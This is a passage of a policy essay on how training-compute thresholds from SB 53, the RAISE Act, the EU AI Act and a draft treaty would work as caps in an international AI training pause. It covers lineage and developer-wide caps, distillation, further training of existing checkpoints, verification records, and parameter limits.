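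Uncertainty about the threshold matters more under a prohibition than under a reporting law. Under SB 53, a developer unsure whether its model used 0.9 or 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations can file the report anyway. This adds little burden for the major developers, which the legislature found already publish safety frameworks voluntarily. Under a prohibition, a cautious developer would have to give up a model that might have been legal. Developers would therefore train as close to the limit as they could, and they would profit from every ambiguity in the definition.

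Verifiers of a pause would also have to look for hidden runs, which are harder to find when the threshold is lower. A secret 100-day run would need about 29,000 H100s to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, well above the roughly 10,000 that Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders can mostly find. A run at the EU's 10²⁵ would fall below that size, and one at the biological threshold of 10²³ would need only about 29 chips, which fit in a few server cabinets. Inspectors enforcing the biological threshold would also have to examine the training data, since that limit applies only to models trained "primarily" on biological sequences. All these thresholds can work tolerably well as reporting rules for honest developers, but only a prohibition at 10²⁶ could be policed mainly by looking for large sites.

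Order 14110 defined a floating-point operation as "any mathematical operation or assignment" involving floating-point numbers. An assignment stores a value without doing any arithmetic, so a literal count would be higher than the usual one. SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't define an operation, and unlike Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, they don't adjust for number format. A pause would need to settle in advance what counts as an operation and whether to adjust for number format.

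SB 53 counts the computation used in the original training run and in "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and then improves it in a series of updates of 3 × 10²⁴ each. The fourth update takes the total past 10²⁶, so the model becomes a frontier model under SB 53, and the developer publishes a report when it releases the new version. If exceeding 10²⁶ were illegal, the offence would be a fairly small update to a model that people may already be using. The rule would have to specify whether the developer must stop there, go back to the third update or withdraw the model. It would also have to define "material", which SB 53 does not. SB 1047 avoided some of these problems by giving fine-tuning its own limit. The EU has a separate test for companies that modify someone else's model,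 based on whether they use more than a third of the original training computation.

Timing is another weak point. SB 53 applies to a developer that has used the stated amount of computation or "intends to use" it. This sensibly covers a company before its run has finished, and does little harm if the company's plans change. But a prohibition that depends on intent would require the verifier to prove what a company was planning. A safer version would require the developer to declare the planned size of every run above some lower figure and let the verifier keep a running count, as Scher and colleagues' draft treaty does.

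A pause that borrowed these thresholds would first have to drop the phrase "as reasonably assessed by the developer", which SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act applied to cost. SB 1047 required only developers of covered models to hire outside auditors, so a company that wrongly placed its model below the threshold would not have had to hire one. In a pause, the verifier has to check the runs that developers declare to be under the limit, because any violations would be among them.

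The EU's presumption would be hard to carry over to a training pause. It suits a reporting law because the Commission can add models to the list or remove them. Under a prohibition, a developer would have to train its model to show that it wasn't especially capable, and the prohibition would forbid that training. The recital behind Article 51, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, says that people may understand a model's capabilities better only after its release, and it calls computation "one of the relevant approximations" for them.

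Exemptions that look harmless in a disclosure law could also undo a pause. The RAISE Act applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. It exempts academic research by universities in the state, and Empire AI, a public research consortium. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government. Rival countries would worry about each other's government projects more than almost anything else, so an international pause could hardly exempt them.

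Under the RAISE Act, no large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. A company can satisfy the rule by filing the statement and paying its share of the office's costs, and the penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. The penalty clause refers to a "large frontier model", a term that the amending bill never defines. This omission matters little when a company only has to file a form, but a company facing an outright ban would use it as its first defence.

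Other penalties are similarly modest. California can fine a company at most $1 million for one violation of SB 53, less than 1% of the $140 million that a run of 10²⁶ operations might cost. SB 1047 would have allowed fines of up to 10% of the computing cost for a first serious violation and 30% for later ones, or $14 million and $42 million for the same run. Even those fines might not deter a company that expected to earn billions from the model. Enforcing a pause would require the power to halt the run itself. SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General seek court orders, but the penalty clauses in SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act provide only for fines.

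Finally, someone must have the power to change the threshold. Order 14110 gave that power to a cabinet secretary, and the EU gives it to the Commission. Either arrangement is acceptable when a change only means more or fewer reports. Under an international pause, raising the limit would legalize larger runs and lowering it could outlaw runs already under way, so no government would want a rival to set it alone. SB 53 leaves changes to the legislature but requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The department must consider, among other things, whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, and whether the definitions are "verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer".

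## Adding up computation across several runs

A per-run cap works only if outsiders can tell where a run starts and stops, but a run has no technically fixed start or end. Engineers stop and restart training, branch a model by training two versions from the same checkpoint, and merge models by averaging their parameters. Erben and colleagues report that merging parallel branches is standard at some companies, and that frequent updates make it hard to tell a new model from a modified old one.

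A cumulative cap limits the total FLOP across several runs, so it matters much less where each run ends. But the drafters then have to decide which runs to add together and whether to include work that helped the model only indirectly.

### Lineage compute

Suppose the cap is 10²⁴ FLOP, the level Scher and colleagues propose. A developer trains a model in ten runs of 9 × 10²³ FLOP, each continuing from the last checkpoint. No run breaks a per-run cap, but training the finished model has taken 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly three times as much as training DeepSeek-V3.

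If the same limit applied to the model's whole history, the developer would exceed it 10²³ FLOP into the second run. On 1,000 H100s at 40% utilization, each run takes about 26 days, and the developer would reach that point on the third day. Under Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, all ten runs are large enough to need approval, so inspectors would know about them, but they would still need a rule requiring them to add the runs together.

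The total for a model's whole history is its lineage compute:

L(m) = Σ c(a), summed over every checkpoint a in A(m)

Here m is the finished model, and A(m) is the set containing m and all the checkpoints it descends from. c(a) is the FLOP used to reach checkpoint a from the checkpoint or checkpoints immediately before it. In the example, each of the ten terms is 9 × 10²³, so L(m) is 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

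Each checkpoint counts only once, which matters when branches merge. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 5 × 10²³ FLOP, continues training it in two separate runs of 2 × 10²³ FLOP each, and averages the two resulting models. The lineage compute is 9 × 10²³ FLOP, just under the cap. Adding the full totals of the two branches would count the base model twice and give 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the developer would appear to exceed the cap.

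Lineage compute can only go up, so a developer who keeps updating a product will eventually reach the cap. But the developer can then start again from random parameters, any number of times.

A pause that ignored later runs would permit the ten-run example and miss the computation spent on post-training. *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) recommended measuring pretraining alone. Fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much computation, and other companies often did it, so regulators would have had to keep remeasuring the same model. This was reasonable for a law that only picked out models for closer scrutiny. But DeepSeek later spent about 20% of the computation for its R1 model on post-training, according to a study by Erben, Heim and colleagues that does count post-training.

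Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, suggest as a compromise that reporting laws count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training computation, whether in one run or across several. They derive the figure from published scaling data, in which about 14.4% more computation lowers a model's prediction error by 2%, roughly the smallest change that can be distinguished from noise. The allowance would spare thousands of small developers from reporting trivial changes. In a pause, the 15% would always have to be measured against the first run. If the new total after each update became the baseline, ten updates of 15% would roughly quadruple a model's total computation without any of them counting.

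### By model, by project or by developer

Lineage is the narrowest of three totals that a cumulative cap could use. A project cap also counts the experiments, abandoned attempts and helper models behind a finished model. A developer-wide cap counts everything a company trains in a given period.

Suppose that in one year a company trains a base model with 6 × 10²³ FLOP, then continues training two copies of it with 2 × 10²³ FLOP each. It releases one copy and discards the other. It also spends 3 × 10²³ FLOP on small experiments for the same model and 5 × 10²³ FLOP on an unrelated model.

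| Type of cap | Computation included | Total | Within 10²⁴ FLOP? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lineage, for the released model | Base and released branch | 8 × 10²³ | Yes |
| Project | Base, both branches and experiments | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Developer-wide, for the year | Everything, including the unrelated model | 1.8 × 10²⁴ | No |

The broader caps would have to be set higher. About 80 H100s running all year perform 10²⁴ FLOP, so a developer-wide cap at that level would shut down most corporate AI research.

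Casper and his co-authors (2025) argue for counting computation by project. They would count everything upstream of the final system except openly available resources. They would also treat partner companies as one developer and regulate families of models together, which makes it harder to lower a total by dividing a project on paper. But research rarely belongs to one project. If an experiment helps a company train three models, the company has to assign the computation to one of them, split it three ways or count it three times.

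A developer-wide cap avoids that problem, although Koopmanschap and Barten list no threshold of this kind. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written with policy staff at Google DeepMind, suggests regulating organizations to avoid disputes over what counts as training a model. But a company could put its whole annual allowance into one model and continue training it the next year. Two companies could also use their separate allowances on the same checkpoint. A lineage cap would cover both cases, so there is a good argument for using the two caps together.

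The choice greatly affects how much work the cap restricts. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that 9.6% of this went to the final training runs of released models. The shares at two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, were 22.6% and 12.3%. The final runs' share of FLOP was probably higher than their share of spending, because chips tend to sit idle more during research than during a big training run. Even so, a lineage cap would leave most of these companies' research computing unrestricted.

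### What belongs in the total

The European Commission's (2025) guidelines for the AI Act contain the most detailed official counting rules. Under these guidelines, developers should count all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities, with some exceptions. Erben and colleagues, who were advising on the same law, use a narrower count that includes only computation that directly changes the parameters or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state.

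| Computation | European Commission | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory experiments | Not counted | Not counted |
| Merged models | Counted | Counted, with any shared base counted once |
| Separate models built into a larger one | Counted | Only the largest one counted |
| Reusable synthetic data | Counted if private, including discarded samples | Not counted |
| Training the teacher in distillation | Not counted | Not counted |

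**Failed runs and hyperparameter searches.** Hyperparameters are settings that engineers choose before training, such as how far to adjust the parameters at each step. Finding good ones can take hundreds of short runs. To count these runs, a verifier would need a log of every experiment and a way to decide which model each one served. Erben and colleagues exclude such runs because experiments advance the whole field more than they improve any one model.

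Leaving discarded runs out of the total lets a developer search without limit, for example by training twenty candidates and keeping the best. The Commission does count computation spent on discarded data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the computation for all 100, because it needed them all to find the 10. The same reasoning seems to apply to the twenty candidates. However, the Commission exempts computation that helps only through what people learn from it, and a developer could argue that this covers finding out which candidate is best.

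**Merged models.** The lineage formula handles merging if the developer has recorded where the branches split. The right count is less clear when a developer builds a larger model out of several separate ones. Erben and colleagues consider ten models of 10²⁵ FLOP each, combined into one. The total is 10²⁶ FLOP, but they recommend using the largest figure, 10²⁵, because combining models doesn't add up their abilities. They admit that this could let developers hide computation, though they saw no evidence of it. Their rule may be adequate for a reporting law. Under a pause, developers would have a strong reason to exploit it, so adding up the parts is safer, even though the total overstates what the combined model can do.

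**Synthetic data** is training material that another model has generated. Epoch AI estimates that generating it for Microsoft's phi-4, which used an unusually large amount, took about a quarter as much computation as the whole pretraining budget. To count this computation, a verifier needs the size of the model that generated the data and the number of tokens it produced, including those the developer threw away. If the developer bought the data, it may not know either figure. The Commission exempts publicly available synthetic data because nobody can reliably tell it from other public text.

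A rule that ignores the computation used to generate training data could miss nearly all the computation behind a model. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to choose each move and only 10¹¹ to learn from it, so counting only the learning would miss more than 99% of the total. Erben and colleagues would count the computation used to play the games, because the games' value for training depended on how well the program was playing at the time. They would exclude the computation used to generate ordinary synthetic text, which any developer could reuse. This distinction is sensible in principle, but to apply it the verifier would have to understand what each batch of data was for.

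In **distillation**, a small "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher". A rule could count the computation used to train the student, run the teacher, and train the teacher. Erben and colleagues include the first two. Casper and his co-authors would add the third, as would Aguirre in *Keep the Future Human*. In its *Appendixes*, he bases the count on a "compute causal graph", which includes every computation that a model's output depends on.

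If the total leaves out the teacher's training, a student can have much of the teacher's ability with far less counted computation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training computation, according to Epoch AI. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation could cut training computation about tenfold, and they suggest lowering the threshold by the same factor for distilled models. Tenfold looks like the high end, since they infer it largely from how much smaller some students are than their teachers. In the experiments they plot, the best students matched ordinary models with 60% less computation, a 2.5-fold saving.

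If the teacher's training counts toward the student's total, a teacher trained with 10²⁵ FLOP would put every student over a cap of 10²⁴, including a tiny model meant for translating menus on a phone. The verifier would also have to identify the teacher, which may belong to a rival, and find out how much computation its training used. Denain and Wu cite a disclosure by Anthropic that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude models. MiniMax would have no way of knowing Claude's training computation, and Anthropic would have little reason to reveal it.

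Pistillo and Villalobos worry about a developer who trains a teacher model above the threshold, never releases it, and sells only the student. A pause reduces this problem because training the teacher would itself be illegal. The remaining gap comes mainly from teachers trained before the pause or under an exemption.

All these counts will be approximate. The Commission accepts estimates within 30%, so a developer that reports 9 × 10²³ FLOP may have used as much as 1.17 × 10²⁴. With a hard cap of 10²⁴, the drafters would have to decide whether developers must leave room for that error. If so, a developer could report no more than about 7.7 × 10²³.

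### When developers divide the work deliberately

The ten runs in the example could be ordinary engineering or an attempt to stay under the cap. Banks face a similar problem when customers split a large transfer into small ones to avoid a reporting requirement, a practice called structuring. Pistillo and Villalobos find the same weakness in SB 1047. The bill's fine-tuning limit applied only to models already over the main threshold, so two training stages that were each below that threshold could have exceeded it together without the law applying.

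*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) examines whether cloud companies could detect work that is split over time, split between providers or disguised as something else, and concludes that detection is probably practical. The argument depends on fewer than ten providers being able to host frontier training. The providers would have to verify their customers' identities, record how each job uses the hardware, and share records of large jobs with one another or with a central body. Most of that information already exists, but providers share little of it, and sharing between countries would require political agreement.

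Seferis and Fist aim only to slow evasion. They would count it as a success if splitting the work stretched a project to three years or more, because the frontier would have moved on by then. That reasoning is weaker under a pause, when the frontier is supposed to stay where it is and a project that took three years could still be ahead of it. Their method also relies on a cloud provider independent of the developer, since a company training on its own chips would be keeping the records on itself.

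### How the evidence changes

To enforce a per-run cap, a verifier needs a record of which chips each job used, for how long and on what workload. A lineage cap also requires the history of each set of parameters, including any training at other sites or by previous owners. Erben and colleagues' list of records for developers to keep covers hardware, utilization, training time and model design, but it omits the starting checkpoint, a record a verifier would need to enforce a lineage cap.

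A developer can build the history by logging a fingerprint, a short code calculated from a file, for the checkpoint at the start and end of every job. If the code at the end of one job matches the code at the start of another, the second job continued from the first. But different codes don't prove that two models are unrelated, because any training in between changes the file. A developer who claims to have started from random parameters should therefore have to produce early checkpoints, so that inspectors can repeat a short stretch of the training. Gaps in the history would have to count against the developer, because otherwise the easiest way to comply would be to lose records.

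A project cap requires all of this, plus a log of experiments and an agreed way to assign them to models. Casper and his co-authors want developers to itemize their reports, which would at least show an auditor what they had included.

For a developer-wide cap, the verifier needs only the company's total chip use, broken down by purpose. Sometimes the number of chips is enough. At full speed in a 16-bit format, 10,000 H100s can perform at most about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, so a company with that many chips can't exceed an annual cap of 10²⁷ using that format. Under a lower cap, the verifier has to establish how the chips' time was split between training and serving customers. It has to find all the chips the company uses, including those it rents, but it doesn't have to trace which earlier models each model was built from.

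## Whether further training of an existing model counts

Every leading developer will enter a pause with saved checkpoints, including some of the best existing models. A developer that continues training one of them starts with everything the model has already learned and needs compute only for the additional training. For the first year or so, the rule on further training of these checkpoints may matter more than the cap on new models.

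Suppose a developer has a checkpoint that took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train and wants to give it another 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP of continued pretraining, which is more next-token prediction, usually on newer or more specialized text. The update would add 4% to the model's total training compute. At 40% utilization in a 16-bit format, 100,000 H100s would need about five months for the original training and six days for the update.

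### Four ways to treat the update

A pause could count only the FLOP performed after it begins, under the same cap that applies to new models. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would forbid the update, which is 20 times that size. A cap of 10²⁷ would allow it, and would also allow a single run large enough to triple the model's total training FLOP.

A pause could instead count all the compute used to train a model, including compute used before the pause began, much as California's SB 53 does for reporting. The updated model's total is 5.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so any cap below 5 × 10²⁶ forbids every further update, even an afternoon of fine-tuning to make the model refuse a newly discovered kind of dangerous request. Unless the pause also restricts the use of models, the company could keep serving the version without the fix.

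Drafters who find this too harsh could set a separate, lower cap for existing models that counts only new training. Or they could treat a retrained model as the same model until the further training exceeds some fraction of the original computation. With a fraction of one third, this checkpoint's limit would be about 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the developer could make eight such updates without exceeding it.

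| Rule | Amount that counts | Ordinary cap of 10²⁴ | Ordinary cap of 10²⁶ | Ordinary cap of 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New FLOP only | 2 × 10²⁵ | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| Whole lineage | 5.2 × 10²⁶ | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Separate cap of 10²³ for old models | 2 × 10²⁵ | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| One third of the original computation | 2 × 10²⁵ | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

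The 10²⁶ column shows why a treaty can't simply ban "training above 10²⁶ FLOP". The developer would count only the compute used for the update, which is a fifth of the limit, while a rival would count all the compute used to train the model, which is five times the limit.

The fraction rule also gives the largest allowance to whoever has the largest model. A third of DeepSeek-V3's training computation is about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the developer in the example could do 150 times as much further training as DeepSeek could on that model. Companies and countries that are behind would have little reason to sign.

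### The draft treaty's cap on old models

Scher and colleagues set a separate cap for post-training, which their draft treaty defines to include "any training performed on an AI created before this Agreement entered into force". Continued pretraining of an old model therefore counts as post-training, whatever the developer calls it. The treaty bans any post-training run above 10²³ FLOP (the Strict Post-training Threshold), which is a tenth of the limit for new models. The update in the example is 200 times this cap.

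Governments can't recall the 50 to 100 models that had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, because many are openly available. A separate cap on further training is meant to prevent large modifications to them instead, which Scher and colleagues think is feasible.

The cap leaves room for repairs. By the formula C = 6ND, it allows about 17 billion tokens of further training for a model that uses a trillion parameters for each token. That is plenty for teaching a model to refuse certain requests, but it adds only 0.02% to the computation originally used to train the checkpoint in the example.

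The wording is weaker on repeated runs. The treaty bans "any post-training run" above the threshold, but neither its definitions nor its article on training adds runs together. Read literally, the treaty would allow 200 successive runs of 10²³ FLOP each, which add up to the forbidden update. The developer would probably not get that far, because either the American or the Chinese inspectors could refuse to approve the next run. The treaty's technical body can also halt a class of runs if monitoring reveals worrying capabilities. But this protection depends on the inspectors' judgement, and runs below 10²² FLOP need no approval.

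The paper gives some support for a stricter reading. Its definition of a training run includes large hyperparameter searches, which consist of many short runs, so an inspector could argue that a planned series of runs also counts as one. Its summary also describes the restriction as one on "total training FLOP". A better draft would settle the question by requiring that all the training a model and its descendants receive after the treaty takes effect be added together.

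A second gap is that the treaty doesn't say when a partly trained model becomes "an AI", which matters for runs in progress on the start date. Suppose a developer has used 5 × 10²³ FLOP of a planned 9 × 10²³. If the latest checkpoint is already an AI, the remaining 4 × 10²³ FLOP is post-training and exceeds the lower cap. Otherwise, the developer may finish the run.

The lower cap is also harder to police. The largest cluster that the treaty leaves unmonitored, 16 H100-equivalents, would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP but only about 73 days to reach 10²³. The treaty also limits unmonitored clusters to 1,280 gigabytes of memory. This helps with the largest models, since a trillion parameters in a 16-bit format take up 2,000 gigabytes before training needs any extra space, but many openly released models are far smaller.

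### The EU's one-third rule

The best-known fraction comes from EU law, where it is used for the narrower question of who carries the legal duties for a model after another company modifies it. The AI Act doesn't specify when those duties pass to the modifier. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) traces this problem to the Act's lack of definitions for an AI model and for the degree of change that creates a new one.

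The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) fill the second gap with an "indicative criterion". A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. The Commission expects a modification of that size to change the model significantly, perhaps in ways that the original developer couldn't foresee. It chose a fraction because training on a given amount of text takes more computation for a larger model, so a fixed limit would treat large and small models differently. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

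The one-third rule doesn't apply to a developer's further training of its own model. The European Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after the start of the large pretraining run as part of the same model's lifecycle, however much computation it takes. That computation still counts towards the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer can't reset the count by starting a new model from old parameters, because the computation used to produce those parameters counts too. For the companies that a pause mainly targets, EU law is therefore closer to a lineage rule than to a fraction rule.

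If a modifier doesn't know how much computation the original model took and can't reasonably estimate it, the guidelines instead set its limit at a third of the relevant legal threshold. That is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP if the Act classes the original as posing systemic risk, and 3.3 × 10²² otherwise. An outside company that carried out the update in the example on a model classed as posing systemic risk would be at 12% of its limit if it knew the original figure, but at six times its limit if it didn't know it and couldn't estimate it. A pause would need a rule that treats the company the same way in both cases.

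The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers will cross the one-third line only in "exceptional circumstances". At least one well-known product crossed it within a year. In March 2026 Cursor, an American programming-tools company, released Composer 2, a coding model built on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A Cursor executive said that only about a quarter of the computation behind Composer 2 came from the base model, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026). By that account, Cursor used about three times as much computation as Moonshot had, which is about nine times the one-third line.

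Composer 2.5 followed in May and started from the same Kimi checkpoint. *Model Drop* (2026), a newsletter, puts Cursor's share of the total training computation at 85%, or nearly six times the computation used to train the checkpoint.

No fraction is obviously right. The 15% that Pistillo and Villalobos propose would give the example checkpoint an allowance of 7.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which the developer would exceed on the fourth update. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the Joint Research Centre, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) conclude that there is no objective point at which an altered model becomes a new one. They suggest looking at behaviour, either by comparing the two models' abilities and answers directly or finding measures of the training that predict how much behaviour will change. They leave the threshold to policymakers.

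Direct comparison, like any test of a finished model, is only possible after the training that a pause is meant to prevent. Predicting the change in advance would avoid this problem, but Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique that can set reliable bounds on it and doubt that one will appear soon.

### How much capability further training adds

The update in the example, which adds 4% more computation, should hardly matter under the usual scaling formulas. Pistillo and Villalobos use one in which a model's prediction error is inversely proportional to the 0.15 power of its training computation. Under that formula, the update lowers the error by about 0.6%, well under the 2% they treat as the smallest detectable change. Adding a third more computation lowers it by only about 4%.

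These figures assume more training of the same kind. Developers often continue training on different data or with reinforcement learning, and the gains then appear in particular skills. Pistillo and Villalobos quote an earlier report on a fine-tuning method that drastically improved performance on some tasks with 0.1% to 1% of the pretraining computation. For the checkpoint in the example, that would be between 5 × 10²³ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Neither fraction rule would cover an update of that size, but the draft treaty's cap would block it.

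Cursor's Composer models show how far a developer can take an existing checkpoint in one field. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor first continued Kimi K2.5's pretraining on mostly programming data and then applied reinforcement learning. Cursor tested whether the first stage helped the second by giving a smaller model, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, three different amounts of continued pretraining. The versions with more pretraining performed better after reinforcement learning. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 ranked third on a coding index from the testing company Artificial Analysis and first on one of its harder programming tests. The ranking partly reflects Cursor's data and methods, so it doesn't show how much each extra FLOP contributed.

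For that, the best evidence comes from small models that play chess. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games. They then fine-tuned the models on worked examples and applied reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. Across 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning, they fitted the results with a straight line:

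R(C) = R₀ + B(log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C₀)

Here R(C) is the share of puzzles that a model solves at the first attempt after C FLOP of reinforcement learning. R₀ is that share at a reference amount, C₀, and B is the gain from each tenfold increase in C. B was larger for models that had trained on more games beforehand. Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in a language model with 1 billion parameters, which they pretrained on between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens of mathematical text.

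If frontier models behave similarly, the effect of an update depends heavily on what the developer did before the pause. Suppose the developer in the example uses its 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for reinforcement learning instead of pretraining. If the model has already had 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP of reinforcement learning, the total rises elevenfold and the score rises by slightly more than B. If it has already had 10²⁶ FLOP, the total rises by only a fifth and the score by about 0.08B. A developer could therefore prepare for a pause by using its computation for pretraining and leaving the early gains from reinforcement learning, which take little computation, for later.

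The straight line can't continue forever. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits an S-shaped curve, in which performance levels off at a ceiling that varies with the training method. The advantage of a stronger starting model is also limited. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) tested models of 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on mathematics and found that larger ones learned more from each unit of computation, but the benefit of extra size shrank towards the top of the range. For a while, the 32-billion-parameter model was ahead of the 72-billion one on equal computation.

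Pretraining and reinforcement learning also improve different things. In the chess experiments, reinforcement learning made models much more likely to solve a puzzle on the first try. For the larger models, it hardly changed the share of puzzles they could solve in 16 tries, and using the same computation for more pretraining often raised that share further. On hard puzzles, though, reinforcement learning sometimes brought out correct moves that the model had almost never made before, so it can do more than make a model more consistent.

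These results count against both the new-FLOP rule and the fraction rule. A new-FLOP rule treats 10²⁴ FLOP of reinforcement learning on a frontier checkpoint the same as 10²⁴ FLOP spent training a new model from scratch, although the first will produce a far more capable model. A fraction rule allows the most further training on the checkpoints that probably gain the most from each tenfold increase. A low, fixed cap for old models fits the evidence better. But the evidence comes mostly from models thousands of times smaller than those a pause would cover, so it can't establish whether 10²³ FLOP is the right level.

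### What the verifier has to establish

A new-FLOP rule requires the least information about past training. The verifier needs a count of the training done since the start date and, for any run in progress on that date, a reliable record of how far it had progressed.

A lineage rule requires the model's training history from before the pause, when the developer may have had no duty to keep records. For the largest models a rough figure is enough, because a checkpoint that took 4 × 10²⁶ or 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP would be far over a cap of 10²⁴ either way. The exact figure matters for models near the cap, whose developers will be tempted to understate it.

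Under a fraction rule, developers gain by overstating the computation used in the original training, because a higher figure gives them a larger allowance. The verifier also needs a more precise figure. If the estimate for the example checkpoint could be 30% too high or too low, the one-third limit could be anywhere from 1.2 × 10²⁶ to 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

If further training has a separate cap, the verifier has to know which weights (trained parameters) existed on the day the treaty took effect, but not how much computation was used to train them. Otherwise, under the draft treaty, a developer could get ten times the allowance by passing off an old checkpoint as the product of a new run.

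Developers could deposit fingerprints of all their checkpoints on that day, which would prove that the files existed without revealing their contents. Koopmanschap and Barten's categories of verification measures do not include an inventory of existing weights. Such an inventory would be incomplete if a developer withheld a checkpoint, and satellites could not detect the omission because weights are only files. The verifier would need a default rule, such as treating any model without a full training record as an old one.

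Then the verifier has to decide whether a later model descends from an old one. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a statistical test that needs only the models' outputs. The tester gives the same varied prompts to the suspected parent, the suspected descendant and a set of unrelated models. The suspected descendant probably descends from the suspected parent if its outputs match the parent's significantly more often than the unrelated models' outputs do.

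The test works only if fine-tuning leaves most of the parent's behaviour intact. That is a fair assumption for an update of 4%, but doubtful for a model like Composer 2.5, whose further training used several times as much computation as the original training. The test could therefore fail on the most heavily retrained models, which are the most important for a pause to catch. It also requires a suspected parent for comparison, and a developer could prevent the verifier from accessing an undeclared checkpoint.

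Composer 2's origins became public by luck, when users noticed references to Kimi and pressed Cursor, which confirmed the connection. Moonshot also confirmed it, in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, and described Cursor's use of the model as part of an authorized partnership. Neither company had broken a rule by retraining the model, so they had little to lose by admitting it. Under a pause, a developer in Cursor's position might face sanctions for the same admission, and would have a strong reason to remove references to the original model before release.

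## Limits on model size and on computing hardware

Unlike the limits on training computation, parameter caps and hardware caps don't require a verifier to find out how a developer trained its models. A parameter cap forbids training any model with more than a set number of parameters. A hardware cap limits how much computing power anyone may gather in one place, whatever they use it for.

### Counting parameters

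Engineers choose a model's parameter count before training begins, so a verifier could object to an oversized design in advance. An inspector with access to the finished model file can also count the parameters years later, without chip logs, utilization figures or a history of checkpoints.

Unfortunately, parameters are only one of the two quantities that determine training computation in C = 6ND. Suppose the cap is 10 billion parameters, and a developer had planned to train a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The developer can spend the same computation on a legal model with 8 billion parameters by using more text:

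6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (131 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The cap would still hinder the developer. A smaller model can store fewer patterns, so the 8-billion-parameter model would probably be weaker than the one it replaced. It would also need 131 trillion tokens of training text, which is something like 100 trillion words. Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* cites an older Epoch AI estimate that about 9 trillion words of high-quality text were available for training. The developer would have to repeat text, accept worse text or generate its own.

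Even so, parameter counts can rank models in the wrong order. Understanding AI recounts that DeepMind's Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, outperformed OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion, because DeepMind trained Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion tokens and GPT-3 was trained on only 300 billion. A cap of 100 billion parameters would have forbidden GPT-3 but allowed Chinchilla. By the formula, Chinchilla took about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP and GPT-3 about 3.2 × 10²³, so a limit on computation would have ranked them correctly.

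The rule also has to specify which parameters count. Many recent models use a design called mixture of experts, in which the parameters are divided into many blocks and only a few of the blocks are used for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters in total but uses only 37 billion for any one token. A cap of 100 billion would forbid it if the rule counted all parameters, but not if the rule counted only those used for each token.

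Counting total parameters is easier, because they are all in the file. But by that count DeepSeek-V3 is nearly ten times the size of the 70-billion-parameter model above, although its training took about half as much computation. Counting active parameters tracks computation better, but it lets developers add as many experts as they like. It also requires the verifier to examine the program that runs the model, because the file's size doesn't show how many experts the program selects.

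File size can be misleading for an ordinary model too. 70 billion parameters take up 140 gigabytes in a 16-bit format and 35 gigabytes in a 4-bit format, which usually loses some quality. A 140-gigabyte file could therefore hold 70 billion or 280 billion parameters, and the inspector has to open it to find out.

Lawmakers and treaty drafters have mostly avoided parameter caps. Koopmanschap and Barten collect thresholds from international proposals, and none of them is a number of parameters. The US government's AI Diffusion rule of 2025, since abandoned, restricted exports of model weights, but it defined the restricted models by training computation rather than model size, according to SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*.

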